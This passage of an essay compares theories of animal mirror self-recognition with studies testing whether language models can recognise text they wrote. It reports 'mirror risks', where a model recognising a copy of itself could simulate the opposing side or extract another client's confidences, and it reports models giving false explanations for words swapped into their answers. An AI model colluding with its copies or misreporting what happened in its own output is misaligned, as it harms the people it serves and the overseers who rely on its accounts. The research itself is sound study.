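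Heyes had already answered the point about infants in 1996. She had described everything an animal must know about itself to pass, without claiming that nothing else was required. An infant and a monkey might also fail for different reasons. This is a fair reply, but it means her account does not explain which animals pass. She accepted this and called her work an early stage of investigation. Her best guess at the key requirement was the ability to use "novel, displaced visual feedback" to guide action. Itakura's macaques seem to have had that ability, at least after training, so passing must require something more.

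The missing requirement could be the skill of touching a spot precisely. The Shanghai monkeys passed after weeks of practising this, and choosing among a few keys may not take the same precision. But the requirement could also be some kind of self-knowledge, as Mitchell, Boyle and others think.

### An octopus that finds a crab by its reflection

Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026), in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, report what they believe is the first evidence of an invertebrate using a mirror to find things. They studied three wild-caught California two-spot octopuses. According to Popular Science's *How smart are octopuses?*, the researchers considered a mark test, but an octopus's skin is covered in sensory cells, so the animal might simply feel the mark. They instead went "a step before self-recognition" and tested whether octopuses can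 use a mirror as a tool.

The researchers let the octopuses get used to the mirror until they would eat in front of it. Kieseler told Popular Science that this species does not normally eat in front of other octopuses. The researchers then hid a live crab in a jar so that an octopus could see it only in the mirror. On the first trial, all three went to the reflection. Each needed 10 to 12 trials to learn to go straight to the crab.

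For the test, an octopus started in a small chamber against the back wall of the tank, facing a mirror. The chamber was open at the top and front. The researchers projected an image of a crab onto the back wall, to the left or right of the chamber, where the octopus could see it only in the mirror. To get a real crab, the octopus had to turn away from the mirror and go to the correct side. Octopuses chose correctly in 22 of the 30 trials in which they made a choice without touching the mirror. An animal that guessed would do at least this well less than 1% of the time. In 59% of the correct trials, the octopus climbed over the side wall of the chamber, moving away from the reflection towards a place it could not yet see.

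Kieseler and colleagues think the octopuses may have related the reflection to a mental map of the tank. But they accept that the animals may have learned only that a crab in one part of the mirror means food in another part of the tank. All three octopuses chose correctly on their first test trial, which the researchers count in favour of a mental map. This is weak evidence, because all three would be right one time in eight by guessing.

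Either way, the octopus only had to work out where the crab was, and an animal can use a mirror to do that without recognizing itself. But unlike Itakura's macaques, these octopuses are not counterexamples to Heyes, because the researchers did not test them for self-recognition.

### Mitchell: matching a felt body to a seen one

Mitchell thinks an animal needs two abilities to recognise itself. It must understand mirror correspondence, which means knowing that reflections are accurate images of things outside the mirror and change when those things change. It also needs kinaesthetic-visual matching, which lets it turn kinaesthesia, the sense of how its body is moving, into a rough visual image of its body and compare that image with what it sees. The image may be no more than an outline showing where each part is.

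The animal can then work out that the reflection shows its own body, because the two have the same outline and move in the same way. It does not need to know anything about its own mind.

Mitchell's model has a longer history than Gallup's. *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997) traces it to Guillaume and describes it as coherent and reasonably accurate in its predictions. The paper calls the self-concept model incoherent.

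Mitchell's account suggests that animals that recognise themselves should also be able to copy movements they cannot see themselves make, since copying a facial expression requires a similar match between feeling and sight. Mitchell and Anderson mention that researchers failed to train a macaque to imitate, while others succeeded with an orangutan. This fits Mitchell's account, but it is only one animal of each species, and Heyes did not think there was any unequivocal evidence that primates can imitate.

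Boyle objects that monkeys already seem to have what the inference requires. They can see much of their own bodies, so they know something about what they look like, and they understand mirrors well enough to find food with them. Mitchell defines mirror correspondence as covering images other than the animal's own, but nobody supposes that monkeys believe reflections are accurate for everything except themselves. Mitchell therefore needs to say what kinaesthetic-visual matching provides that ordinary sight does not. If it provides nothing more, lacking it does not explain why monkeys fail.

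A monkey cannot see its own face directly, but it could start by matching its arm to the reflection. It can see its own arm and the reflected arm move together, and the reflected arm is attached to the reflected face.

### Suddendorf and Butler: comparing the image with an expectation

Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler (2013) think the animal compares its reflection with what it expects to look like. They build on Josef Perner's argument that a child needs one mental model of himself in reality and another of himself in the mirror. The second model is a secondary representation, one that can depart from present reality, as when someone thinks about the past or imagines a possibility. To recognise himself, the child has to see that both models are of the same person. The first model could come from kinaesthesia, but Suddendorf and Butler think it could also come from seeing one's own body.

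Their main evidence is a 2006 experiment by Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter, who secretly changed infants' clothing before marking them. The infants did worse on the test, but much better once they had a chance to find out what they were wearing. The reflection moved with the infants in both cases, so if matching movements were enough, the change of clothes should not have made much difference. Mitchell has criticised the experiment. Still, the mark test seems to rely on expectations, since an animal that doesn't know what its forehead normally looks like has no reason to be surprised by a red spot on it.

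Video lets researchers test movement and appearance separately. The University of Queensland project *The nature of self-recognition* planned to do this with children aged two to four, using digital video to change how the child's image looked and whether it followed the child's movements. Children who rely mainly on Mitchell's kind of matching should recognise themselves in a live image that looks wrong, while those who rely mainly on a stored appearance should do better with an image that looks right but lags behind.

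Monkeys are a problem for this account too. A monkey that finds food with a mirror can apparently connect an object with its reflection, and the account does not explain why it cannot do the same with its own body. Suddendorf and Butler suggest that all great apes have the general ability to compare representations but that not every ape applies it to itself. That would explain why some chimpanzees fail, but not why applying the ability to oneself is difficult.

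### Boyle: the thought "that's me"

Boyle thinks the difficult part is the conclusion itself, "that's me". A woman who feels angry can't sensibly wonder whether it is really someone else who feels it. But if she sees an angry face in live video of a crowd and decides that the face is hers, she might be wrong about whose it is. Philosophers call her judgement that she feels angry "immune to error through misidentification". Her judgement about the face is not immune, because it depends on identifying a particular thing as herself.

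Boyle calls the ability to make the first kind of judgement subjective self-awareness, and thinks most animals have it. An animal that feels hungry does not have to work out who is hungry. Recognising a reflection requires what she calls objective self-awareness, the ability to think of oneself as an object among others. She compares this recognition to an episode in *Winnie-the-Pooh* in which Pooh follows tracks around a thicket, thinking a creature called a woozle made them, until Christopher Robin tells him he has been walking in circles. Pooh then realises that he made the tracks himself.

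The thought "that's me" only identifies two things as the same, without attributing any bodily or psychological property to the thinker. The evidence for it is likely to be bodily, so Boyle does not deny that an animal needs to know something about its body to recognise itself, but she thinks this is not enough. When a monkey connects food with the food's reflection, it relates two views of something in the world. To recognise itself, it would have to relate something in the world to the "I" that feels hunger and pain, and thinking of itself as "I" involves no description of its appearance. Boyle thinks this explains why monkeys can understand other reflections but not their own.

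Boyle argues by elimination. Monkeys know roughly what they look like and how mirrors work, so she concludes that they must lack the ability to think "that's me". This conclusion depends on her having considered every other plausible explanation. Monkeys with objective self-awareness could still fail if they cannot use a mirror to aim precisely. The second group of Shanghai monkeys supports that explanation, because they had practised only on a board beside them, and touching a board seems unlikely to teach a monkey to think of itself as an object. But Boyle allows that training might develop objective self-awareness, and the monkeys also inspected their own bodies without being taught to, which suggests that they had gained more than an accurate reach.

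A sign of objective self-awareness that does not depend on mirrors would help. Winnie-the-Pooh follows a set of tracks until he realizes they are his own, and an experimenter could similarly test whether an animal following a trail treats it differently after finding out that it made the trail itself.

*Mental vs. Embodied Models of Mirrored Self-Recognition* (2008) argues that we do not have to explain mirror self-recognition as a conclusion the animal draws from a mature self-awareness, and sketches an "embodied" alternative.

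### From recognition to a self-concept

Even if a chimpanzee thinks "that's me", it may not have a self-concept in Gallup's sense. In a 1998 paper that Boyle quotes, Gallup described a self-concept as including a sense of identity, of psychological continuity over time and of agency. A mirror shows an animal only its body. The animal uses its mind to match the reflection to itself, but it does not have to think about its mind to do so, just as someone can see a tree without thinking about seeing.

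In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Stephane Savanah defended a version of Gallup's inference. He argued that an animal that passes must treat the reflection as a symbol, that this requires concepts, and that having any concepts eventually leads to a concept of oneself as an agent. Boyle replies that treating something as a symbol is different from having a concept of it. A person can recognise that an object is a painting without knowing what it depicts, or take it to stand for a landscape without classifying it as a painting. She also doubts the last step, since an animal could connect blades with cutting without learning that agents do the cutting, or that it is an agent itself.

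De Waal credits every animal with some sense of self, which makes the third step easier but less interesting. On his view, a chimpanzee that passes has a self-concept, but passing is not the evidence for it. His minimal self-concept is closer to Heyes's body concept than to Gallup's self-concept. Many disagreements about whether a species "has a self-concept" may be partly about which of these the speaker means.

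De Waal has good evidence that animals that fail differ from one another. A robin may keep attacking its reflection, while dogs and cats soon learn to ignore theirs. A macaque's heart rate rises at first when it meets a stranger, but drops immediately when it sees its own reflection. Sorting animals into passes and failures hides these differences. But we can rank animals on a scale without knowing what they gain as they move up it. De Waal says that training, or a mark the animal can feel, can bring a macaque closer to recognising itself. That is compatible with each of Heyes's, Mitchell's and Boyle's explanations of why macaques fall short without such help.

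### From a self-concept to other minds

Gallup thought that a self-aware animal could use its own experience to model the experiences of others. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states a theory of mind. To model others in this way, a chimpanzee would need to know a good deal about its own mental life, such as what frightens it and how fear makes it behave, and it learns none of this by finding dye on its brow.

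Heyes also cited a study reporting that autistic children begin to use mirrors to inspect their bodies at the same age as other children, although she described them as apparently unable to ascribe beliefs to others. Mitchell and Anderson replied that the youngest autistic children anyone had tested were three years old, an age by which most children already pass. This undermines the claim about age. But if the autistic children did inspect themselves in mirrors and could not ascribe beliefs, then a child can have the first ability without the second.

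A more direct test of the fourth step is whether a species that passes the mark test understands what others know. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, which Heyes describes, one trainer hid food in one of four containers while another was out of the room. Each trainer then pointed at a container. Two of the four chimpanzees quickly learned to trust the trainer who had hidden the food. Next, a third person hid the food while both trainers were present, but one had a paper bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees did about as well as before. But they began at chance, so they may have learned during those trials not to trust the man with the bag, without understanding what he could see.

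Boyle and Mitchell both think self-recognition may be related to more sophisticated abilities, including planned deception. But Boyle claims only that it could be a step towards them, and says that recognising oneself is not evidence of having them.

### A pigeon, a crow and a fish

The accounts differ in what they imply about three animals: the pigeon that passes after training, the crow that checks whether its reflection follows its movements but ignores the mark, and the wrasse that sees a photograph of itself. Most of the accounts predate the fish experiments, and the table gives what seems to follow from each account rather than predictions stated in it.

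| Account | Trained pigeon | Crow that checks contingency | Fish facing its photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: self-concept | Its pass is a simulation | Fails because it lacks a self-concept | Should not recognise itself |
| Heyes: using feedback from one's own body | Can pass without a self-concept | Could pass if it learned to use the feedback | Gets no feedback, so must rely on earlier learning |
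| Mitchell: felt outline | Can pass by combining trained skills, without matching | Should pass if it can match outlines and understands mirrors | Cannot tell its face from a stranger's by outline |
| Suddendorf and Butler: stored appearance | Can peck at the dot without comparing it with an expectation | Fails if it does not connect the image with its own appearance | Can recognise itself after learning its face |
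| Boyle: "that's me" | Can pass without having the thought | Fails because it does not draw the conclusion | Must identify the pictured fish as itself |
| de Waal: degrees | Its trained pass tells us little | Understands mirrors at an intermediate level | Should not scrape if it needs to feel the mark |

The pigeon's pass does little to help us choose between these accounts, since each can explain it. A more informative test would change the pigeon's appearance in a way that the researchers had never rewarded it for noticing. A bird that has learned only to peck at dots should ignore the change, while one that recognises itself might investigate it.

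The crow's failure is hard for Mitchell to explain if contingency checking shows that it can match its movements to what it sees. He could reply that the crow notices only that the movements happen at the same time, and does not form an image of its own outline. The failure fits Boyle's account, but so would almost any failure by an animal that understands mirrors. Training would give a better test. If a crow learned to touch spots on a wall that it could see only in a mirror, and then passed the mark test, Heyes's account would gain support. If it learned to touch the spots just as accurately but still failed the mark test, it would seem more likely that the crow lacked some form of self-knowledge.

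The wrasse experiments distinguish best between the accounts, because a wrasse couldn't use contingency or a rough outline to work out which photograph shows its own face. Wrasses mostly stopped attacking their own photographs once they had used a mirror, which supports Suddendorf and Butler's idea of a stored appearance. Mitchell's account could still explain how the fish first recognised themselves in the mirror.

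The photographs with a spot added, which led six fish to scrape their own unmarked throats, are also the closest thing here to Boyle's "that's me". If the fish were trying to remove the spot in the picture, they had mistaken a mark on the pictured fish for one on themselves. Boyle's account allows for this mistake, because an animal that learns about itself through an image can be misled by it. A fish that had merely grown used to a familiar face would have had no reason to scrape. Still, Heyes could say that the six had learned from the mirror to connect that face with sensations from their own bodies, without any thought about whose face it was.

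### What a pass supports on every account

Suppose an animal touches a mark on its body when it can see the mark in a mirror, but does not touch that spot without the mirror or without the mark, and does not touch itself when it sees a marked companion. Under all of these accounts, we can conclude that the animal learned about its own body from the reflection and directed its action at its body instead of at the glass. It must also be able to distinguish its body from the rest of the world, but so can many animals that fail the test.

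This amounts to self-attribution in action, provided that "treating something as one's own" does not imply having a thought about it. The description applies to both the trained pigeon and the chimpanzee. The animal need not have a lasting image of its own appearance, since the pigeon may have needed only a habit of pecking at dots. It also need not know that the reflection is of itself, because on Heyes's account an animal can use the information in a reflection without knowing what the reflection is.

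## Asking a language model whether it wrote a text

A language model has no body to touch or scrape, so researchers show it a text and ask who wrote it. Its answers count as evidence only if they are right more often than chance.

### Three ways to ask

When researchers ask a model which of two texts it wrote, it can be right half the time by guessing. Some models also tend to choose the first text, or the second, whatever it contains. Researchers can guard against this by showing every pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first text then gets exactly half right. This keeps the bias from looking like recognition, but a strong bias can still hide a model's ability to recognize its own writing.

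A habit of giving the same answer distorts a model's score more when it judges one text at a time and answers yes or no. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on its own texts and 0% on everyone else's, so its overall score is just the share of texts it wrote. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | "Yes" to its own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | Overall score if half the texts are its own | Overall score if one in ten is its own |
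|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Has some ability | 60% | 30% | 65% | 69% |

The third model answers "yes" twice as often for its own texts as for other people's, which shows a real but modest ability to recognize its own writing. But when only one text in ten is its own, its accuracy is 21 percentage points lower than that of a model that always answers "no". Comparing how often it answers "yes" for its own texts and for other people's is therefore a better test of self-recognition than accuracy.

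Researchers can also give the model a list of candidates and ask which one wrote the text. With ten names, a random guess is right 10% of the time. This is harder than a yes-or-no question because the model has to know which name is its own, and it helps to know how the other candidates write. A model may also favour certain names, just as it may favour answering "yes".

### Choosing the best answer

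Researchers disagreed early on about whether models can recognize their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that some models could tell their own writing from that of other models and people. The same year, *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, by Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, reported no consistent self-recognition in any of ten models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two findings.

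Davidson and colleagues were concerned about "mirror risks". For example, if both sides in a lawsuit used copies of the same model as their lawyers, a copy that recognised its opponent could simulate what the other side would do next, or try to work out what the other client had said in confidence.

Their test resembles a bank's security questions. Each model wrote 500 questions meant to help it tell its own answers from those of other models. A typical question asked for any person, object or concept and three of its attributes or powers. This has no correct answer, so a model with some information about its own habits might pick out its own answer. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. Even the model that had written a question lacked this information, because its input contained nothing from the earlier session. The researchers threw out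 answers that named a model or its maker. Finally, they showed each model a question with two, three or five answers, including its own, and asked it to choose its own. Each model made more than 45,000 choices.

To compare choices among different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and scores for the model's own answer have a mean of *X* and the same standard deviation. If *X* is zero, the model is guessing. If *X* is one, it picks its own answer 76% of the time from two and about 49% of the time from five, so those two percentages indicate the same ability. Most models' results fitted this assumption reasonably well, though Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than expected with more answers, and GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B did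 worse.

About half of the models chose their own answers more often than chance, but the other models' results make recognition a less likely explanation. Several of those models chose their own answers much less often than chance because they consistently preferred answers by particular other models. The models also roughly agreed about which answers to prefer, and their order of preference resembled public rankings of the models' capability, except for GPT-4.

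If every model picked the better answer as its own, then in any comparison between two models, the one that wrote the better answer would seem to recognise its own writing and the other would not. The strongest model would score near 100% and the weakest near 0%, and the average would be 50%. A researcher who tested only the strongest model would report excellent self-recognition.

As a check, the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, and found much the same pattern. This check is similar to the period without a mirror in an animal study, since it shows what the subject does when self-recognition is not involved. The matching pattern is good evidence that the weaker models were judging quality. Results for the strongest models are harder to interpret, because the answer they had written was usually also the best one.

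On some questions, a few models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues read the answers to these questions and often found a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Llama 3 70B, for instance, tended to compliment the user. No more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any single question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

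The models also had strong position biases. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preference between two answers but leaned towards the last when there were three or five. Longer answers strengthened these biases. Davidson and colleagues varied the order of the answers, using every possible order for pairs, so the biases probably did not produce false signs of self-recognition, though they may have hidden real ones.

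### Crediting GPT and Claude

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran the yes/no and list designs on ten newer models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts.

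In the yes/no test, only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and GPT-5 almost never answered "yes", even for their own texts. GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts. Gemini answered "no" for most short texts and "yes" for most long ones, so the lowest score on the long texts, 11.4%, was presumably Gemini's.

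Bai and colleagues treat scores below 90% as failures, but a model with some ability to recognize its own texts can score lower, as the third imaginary model in the table above would, at 69%. They also report each model's F1, which combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. No model reached 30%, but that does not rule out some ability either, because the third imaginary model would have an F1 of 28%, and one that always said "yes" would have 18%. The results are therefore better evidence of strong answering habits than of a complete lack of ability. They may also conflict less than they seem to with *Investigating the ability of LLMs to recognize their own*, which reports that a chat model was right 58% to 83% of the time on single texts, where chance was 50%.

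The results of the list test are less favourable to the models, which named the right author between 10% and 11% of the time for both short and long texts, about as often as random guessing would. But their answers were not random. For the long texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. For the short texts, the figure was 94.0%. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves for a long text, and five for a short one. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all of its own texts and wrong about all the others.

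A model that credits every text to GPT-4.1 is right 10% of the time, the same as one that guesses at random. Accuracy alone can't reveal this bias, so one also has to check how often the model names each candidate.

Four of the models, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM, produced written reasoning that the researchers could examine. These models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and associated them with good writing. They treated "mini" or "flash" in a model's name as a sign of lower quality, and sometimes assumed that Chinese models write differently. This resembles the habit that Davidson and colleagues found, but here the models seem to have taken the further step of judging how good a text was and then crediting it to a family with a reputation for good writing. When the judging model belongs to such a family, as Claude does, this produces claims of authorship that don't depend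 on recognising its own style.

The reasoning also contained mistakes about the candidate models. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet, presumably because its training data predated the model's release. In another case, it attributed a text to Claude because of the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

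When Bai and colleagues asked the ten models who they were, nine always named the right family. GLM did so half the time and otherwise said it was Claude. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference. But a model that knows its family may not know its exact name, so it could find a text familiar and still fail to connect it with "gpt-5" on a list. A chimpanzee does not need to know its name to reach for its own brow in the mirror test.

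Some of the "no" answers may reflect caution. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" in its reasoning because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea. Bai and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies trained their models not to recognise themselves, to avoid seeming conscious. If so, a test that relies on what a model says about itself would partly measure how it was trained to answer. Similarly, a chimpanzee that had learned not to touch its face around others could fail the mirror test even if it recognised itself.

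### Telling a model from a person

*AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether Bard, ChatGPT and Claude could each distinguish their own text from text written by people. Bard and ChatGPT did so with high accuracy, but Claude did not. Bard and Claude were poor at detecting ChatGPT's text, which suggests that ChatGPT had some advantage in detecting its own.

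*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model with a person in its self-recognition task. The task is adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions that Laine and colleagues introduced in *Me, Myself, and AI* to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Each model first continues a short opening passage. The researchers pair its continuation with the human author's and label the two writers "ENTITY 1" and "ENTITY 2". In one version, the model has to decide which entity it is. In the other, it sees two new texts by the same writers and has to match each text to its writer. Random guessing would score 50% on average in both versions.

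The matching version does not require a model to know anything about itself. AIMS Lab's *SAD*, a Stanford page with sample items from the original dataset, includes an item that shows the model two passages about computer agents that exchange opinions, one written by each of two entities. The model then has to decide which entity wrote which of two other passages, both about the acoustics of a soundboard. A reader who had written none of the four passages could answer by comparing styles.

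When a model is asked which of two texts it wrote, its answer is a claim about itself. But if a human wrote the other text, a model that knows it is an AI and can tell machine writing from human writing can choose correctly without recognising anything particular to itself. Replacing the human writer with a second model would remove this shortcut.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), on 15 abilities, including self-recognition, planning and knowledge of social customs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 64.2 and GPT-5 with extended reasoning at 63.6. Because the overall score combines all 15 abilities, it is a poor measure of how well a model recognises its own text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only model to score above chance (50) on every ability, though the others did not necessarily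 fall short on self-recognition. For the original dataset, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes mixed results on self-recognition, with some models clearly above chance.

Li and colleagues assigned people a score of 100% when comparing them with models, because all three people in a pilot study got every self-recognition question right. This comparison favors people because, as the researchers acknowledge, a person may remember writing a text, whereas the model has to judge from the text alone. A fairer test would use short continuations that people had written years earlier and forgotten.

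### Finding a change in one's own story

The closest text version of Gallup's mirror test is the one Zhu, Bassman and colleagues adapted from it in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025). One model writes a story, and a second model, which may be another copy of the first, rewrites one part of it to serve as the hidden mark. The first model then reads the altered story and has to say which part changed. The researchers used six leading models and 36,000 stories.

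The models that wrote the stories found the changed part more often than they would have by guessing. Their success varied a great deal with which model wrote the story and which altered it, and one model could be good at spotting another's changes without the reverse being true. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

A model can find the change without any notion of authorship. An editor can notice that somebody has rewritten a paragraph of a stranger's novel, because it sounds different or contradicts what came before. The model is also told that there is a change to find, whereas nobody tells a chimpanzee to look for dye.

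To test whether authorship helps, one would have models search each other's stories as well as their own. The percentages below, for models A and B, are invented.

| What is really happening | A searches A's stories | A searches B's stories | B searches A's stories | B searches B's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in A's stories are easier to find | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Each model has an advantage with its own stories | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

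Someone who tested only model A would get the same two numbers in both cases and might conclude that A recognises its own work. The figures for B show that in the first case A's stories are easier for both models. As with the four counts that Heyes wanted from chimpanzees, the evidence is in the interaction, here between the model that judges a story and the model that wrote it. Even a clear advantage with its own stories may only mean that a model finds its own prose easy to predict, so that a foreign sentence stands out more.

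In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed the answers of 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) while they were still writing them. Whenever a model wrote "the" in an answer to a simple factual question, a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", before the model continued. Cetoli did not warn the models or ask them about tampering, and cites evidence that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether they noticed interference. The same bias affects single-text authorship tests.

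Every model registered the change in one sense, by assigning lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote next. Cetoli compared the eight tokens after each swap with the model's answer to the same question without tampering. The typical probability of a token fell by about 6% in the least affected model and 42% in the most affected. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and in between 1% and 46% the model remarked that a word was out of place. In fewer than one in 1,000 did it say that a word had been substituted. A panel of three language models, all among the 19 tested, scored the replies, and Cetoli would have preferred people to label at least some of them.

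The replies that did comment on the odd word usually gave a false explanation. After "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the number of days in a week, one model's reply contained an apology and what it had supposedly meant to write. Another reply explained the word as an attempt to be playful. Others attributed it to a typing error in the user's question.

A test of altered text might measure a model's surprise at the change or whether the model treats the text as its own, and these results separate the two. A strange word makes what follows harder to predict, presumably in anybody's text, so the rise in surprise is not evidence that the model treats the answer as its own. An explanation such as "I meant to write something else" does treat the answer as the model's own, but it is false because the model did not choose the word. Cetoli could test whether the surprise depends on who wrote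 the text by planting the same odd words in someone else's text and measuring the models' surprise at them. The models were all small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and many used compressed weights, so larger ones might explain the swaps better.

### Judging a finished text

All these tests except Cetoli's are like showing an animal a photograph rather than a mirror, because the text does not respond to anything the model does. To answer correctly, the model needs either prior information about how it writes or a clue in the text that makes that information unnecessary.

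A failure on such a test is therefore hard to interpret. The cleaner wrasses stopped attacking photographs of themselves only after they had a chance to learn their own faces in a mirror. A language model may never have had a comparable chance to read its own writing and learn that it was the writer. A model that reasons at length before answering could create that chance by drafting its own answer to the same question and comparing that draft with the text in the test. This would be most practical in a test like that of Davidson and colleagues, which shows the model the question as well as the answers.

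Cetoli's set-up gives the model partly live feedback, because the model's own words become part of what it reads next, except where the program interferes. But the model has no reason to experiment, and the interference destroys most of the answers before the model could learn much from them.

The evidence on large commercial models is also getting old. The newest ones that Bai and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested date from August 2025, although Li and colleagues published their benchmark in July 2026. Cetoli tested some newer models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, but all his models are comparatively small, and he did not ask them who wrote anything. None of these studies covers a model released since the middle of 2026. Developers have replaced most of the models described here, so the low scores are evidence about a particular generation of systems. For example, GPT-5 wrongly treated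 "gpt-5" as nonexistent, an error that a later model with more recent training data might not make.

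## Which cues and internal signals recognition rests on

Comparing token probabilities can be enough to identify which model wrote a text. Suppose a language model writes 100 tokens and gives each one a probability about 5% higher, on average, than a rival model would have. That is an advantage of about 0.05 nats (units of log-probability) per token. Log-probabilities add across tokens, so the advantage over the whole text is about 5 nats, which makes the text about 148 times as probable under the first model as under the rival (*e*⁵ ≈ 148). Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be the author could now be 99% sure it was the first.

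This calculation needs two lists of probabilities and no representation of a self, and it gives the same answer whoever runs it. It favours the true author because the texts a model samples from its own probabilities are, on average, at least as probable under that model as under any other. If this advantage follows a bell curve across texts, about 6% of the model's own 100-token texts would still look more like the rival's. A 20-token summary with the same advantage per token gives odds of only 2.7 to 1 for the true author.

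A model that has to determine whether it wrote a text is at a disadvantage, because it directly computes only its own probabilities. It could use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprise per token. But an advantage of 0.05 nats per token lowers perplexity by only about 5%, say from 10.5 to 10, and perplexity varies much more than that between texts. A low perplexity may mean that the model wrote the text, or that the text is easy to predict.

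### How much predictability gives away

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, measured how well perplexity works with short texts. Four small models summarised BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and the researchers tried to tell these summaries from the BBC's own. They compared perplexity with a simple classifier trained on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads. The classifier used the average of each summary's activations at one layer.

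The table shows how often each method would rank a random model summary above a random human one as more likely to be the model's. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Perplexity, with the article | Perplexity, summary alone | Activations, with the article | Activations, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 32.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
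| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Perplexity identifies a model's own summaries almost perfectly when the model also sees the article and the instructions, because it is then predicting the summary it would write itself. Without them, perplexity mostly measures how ordinary the sentence is, which is weak evidence of who wrote it. For Ministral, the human summaries even had lower perplexity than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that some of the BBC texts were in its training data.

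The classifier hardly needed the article, and it did not depend much on formatting or length either. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

The classifier is a separate program, however, and nobody asked the models who had written anything. It had learned only to tell one model's summaries from people's. Ardoin and colleagues also tested it on other models' summaries. The classifier that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations was 98.0% accurate with Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate with Ministral's, so it detected another model's writing at least as well as Llama's own. The classifier that read Ministral's activations was only 77% to 81% accurate with the Llama models' summaries, which is some sign of a trace specific to Ministral's own writing. But most of what these classifiers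 detect seems to be machine writing in general, and a classifier trained to separate Llama's summaries from Ministral's would have been a better test of self-recognition.

### The chat version and the base version

Finding out what a model's own answers depend on requires asking the model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did this with two versions of Llama 3 8B in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version also went through post-training, which teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant. They collected summaries and continuations from four sets of texts and showed the model each pair of texts in both orders.

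The chat version told its own text from a human's in all four sets, and from other models' in three. Part of this success came from length, since the chat version usually wrote more than the people did and tended to choose the longer text. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. Its ability to tell its writing from a human's shrank on most sets but did not disappear. On the one set where people had written more than the model, its score improved, because length no longer misled it.

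The base version failed. When lengths differed, it used length as a cue but took the longer texts to be someone else's, although its own were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat version was using knowledge of how it writes. This is plausible, but a preference for fuller answers would have produced the same choices, and Davidson and colleagues had found that models often pick the answer they prefer. Such a preference is less able to explain the results of the test with single texts, in which the chat version beat chance on three of the four sets, with a best score of 66%, and the base version beat chance on none.

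The chat version had the information to estimate perplexity roughly, and could have done better by using it. Its own text was less surprising to it (had lower perplexity) than the human's in 54% to 99% of pairs, depending on the set. On the 99% set, always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been almost perfect. But the model's choices had almost no correlation with the difference in perplexity.

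Ackerman and Panickssery think that the chat version instead relied on experience it gained with its own outputs during post-training. If so, it had learned what its own writing is like, as the wrasses learned their own faces from a mirror, and could compare a finished text with that.

### An internal direction for "I wrote this"

They then looked for the answer inside the network. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the chat version had correctly identified who wrote each text, and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own. The result is a direction, meaning a pattern of change across thousands of internal numbers. They removed the parts that related only to answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or "I" or "he".

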